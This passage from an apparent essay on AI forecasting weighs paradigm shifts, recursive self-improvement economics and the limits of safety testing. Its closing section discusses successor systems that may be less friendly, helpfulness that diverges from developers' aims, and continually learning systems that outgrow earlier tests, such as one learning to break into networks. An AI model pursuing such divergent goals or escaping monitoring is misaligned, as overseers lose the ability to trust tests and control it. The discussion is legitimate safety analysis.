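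Developing the idea would also take time, as ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer. Alexander answers that companies spent most of those years scaling up and now have the computers. This is reasonable for hardware, but the Transformer, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and Canon layers all looked unpromising in some early or small tests. Inventors might drop an idea after such results, and having more computers would not help if they did.

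His last argument does not depend on Lindy's law. He argues that companies will have little reason to switch while larger language models keep improving. If the gains stop, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try alternatives they already have, after which progress will continue at its former rate. This is the easiest part of his case to test. If language models stopped improving and the laboratories were still stuck three years later, his estimate of a few months would be wrong, although a three-year wait would be unremarkable under the formula. Byrnes would object that progress would be faster than before, since he expects a successor to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most.

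### Automating research with concepts people already have

Some forecasters think AI research could speed up dramatically without a new paradigm because, as one of Byrnes's critics argued, the field has many untried uses for existing concepts. On this view, automated researchers would need to learn little that is really new, although the critic allows that better methods of continual learning may be needed first.

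The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, supports the idea that small steps add up. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of just over 4% each. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole improvement would have taken a little under three person-years. But when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, they made only small contributions.

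*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. The robot could save a lot of work in an orchard full of low apples, but people would still have to pick the high ones. The speedrun record was already highly optimised, so most of the easy improvements had probably been made.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's help with AI research would make progress accelerate by itself, with no increase in human researchers or computing power. In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves. C is the capability of the models, and Ȧ is the speed at which research improves A. An elasticity ε(Y, X) is the percentage by which Y rises when X rises by 1%. Progress sustains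 its own acceleration if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term covers how past discoveries affect the speed of new ones. The product covers the feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% gain in capability then speeds up research by 0.8%, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the total is 0.8, and the acceleration dies out. If it speeds up research by 1.4%, the product is 0.7, the total is 1.1, and the acceleration continues.

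Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the feedback loop to sustain itself. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, roughly 60% of what is needed. A loop of that strength still matters, because if each round of improvement caused another 60% as large, the total would eventually reach two and a half times the first round.

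The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and the return appears to be rising. Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The laboratories' automation figures do not resolve this uncertainty because they do not measure how much faster research gets done.

The paper also describes how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second part's use tenfold reduces the total from 100 to 55, but cutting it a hundredfold reduces the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where improvements take few resources to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where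 they take many, as in designing architectures.

If this is right, automation could achieve a lot with known concepts while the search for a new paradigm remained slow. Research agents did best when they had a quick score to improve, which is consistent with this. The optimistic view would lose support if agents took over most research work but algorithmic efficiency grew no faster than before. If capabilities kept accelerating while staff and computing power stayed constant, that would show the loop had become strong enough.

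### Safety tests on a system that learns differently

Companies now judge the safety of language models largely by testing how they behave. If systems in the next paradigm learn differently, good results on those tests may be little evidence that the new systems are safe. Byrnes thinks the abilities of language models come almost entirely from imitating human text, and he expects a brain-like successor to learn mainly by finding out what earns a reward. In an interview with Liron Shapira, he warns that the next generation of AI will not be as friendly as Anthropic's Claude seems today.

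Continual learning adds a more practical problem, because test results can go out of date. Suppose a tester finds that a system cannot break into a computer network. If its weights stay fixed, the result remains informative as long as people use the system with similar tools and instructions. A system that keeps learning could fail on Monday and learn to break in by Friday. Byrnes also expects the new systems to look unimpressive until shortly before they become dangerous, which would leave little time to design new tests.

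Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a new paradigm. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he points out that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, until people invented junk food. He thinks the helpfulness of present AI could likewise diverge from what its developers wanted once its circumstances change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that methods of securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems will matter much more if those systems can build their own successors.

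People can doubt language models without sharing this worry. LeCun also expects a different kind of AI, yet he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The argument supports only the conclusion that developers would have to test a successor afresh. Whether it would be more dangerous depends on how they train it and what goals it learns, and nobody can observe either yet. The concern would become less pressing if systems trained without human text did as well as language models on the same tests of honesty and obedience, and still did after months of further learning. Today's self-taught systems mostly play games and do not use language, so they cannot take most of those tests.
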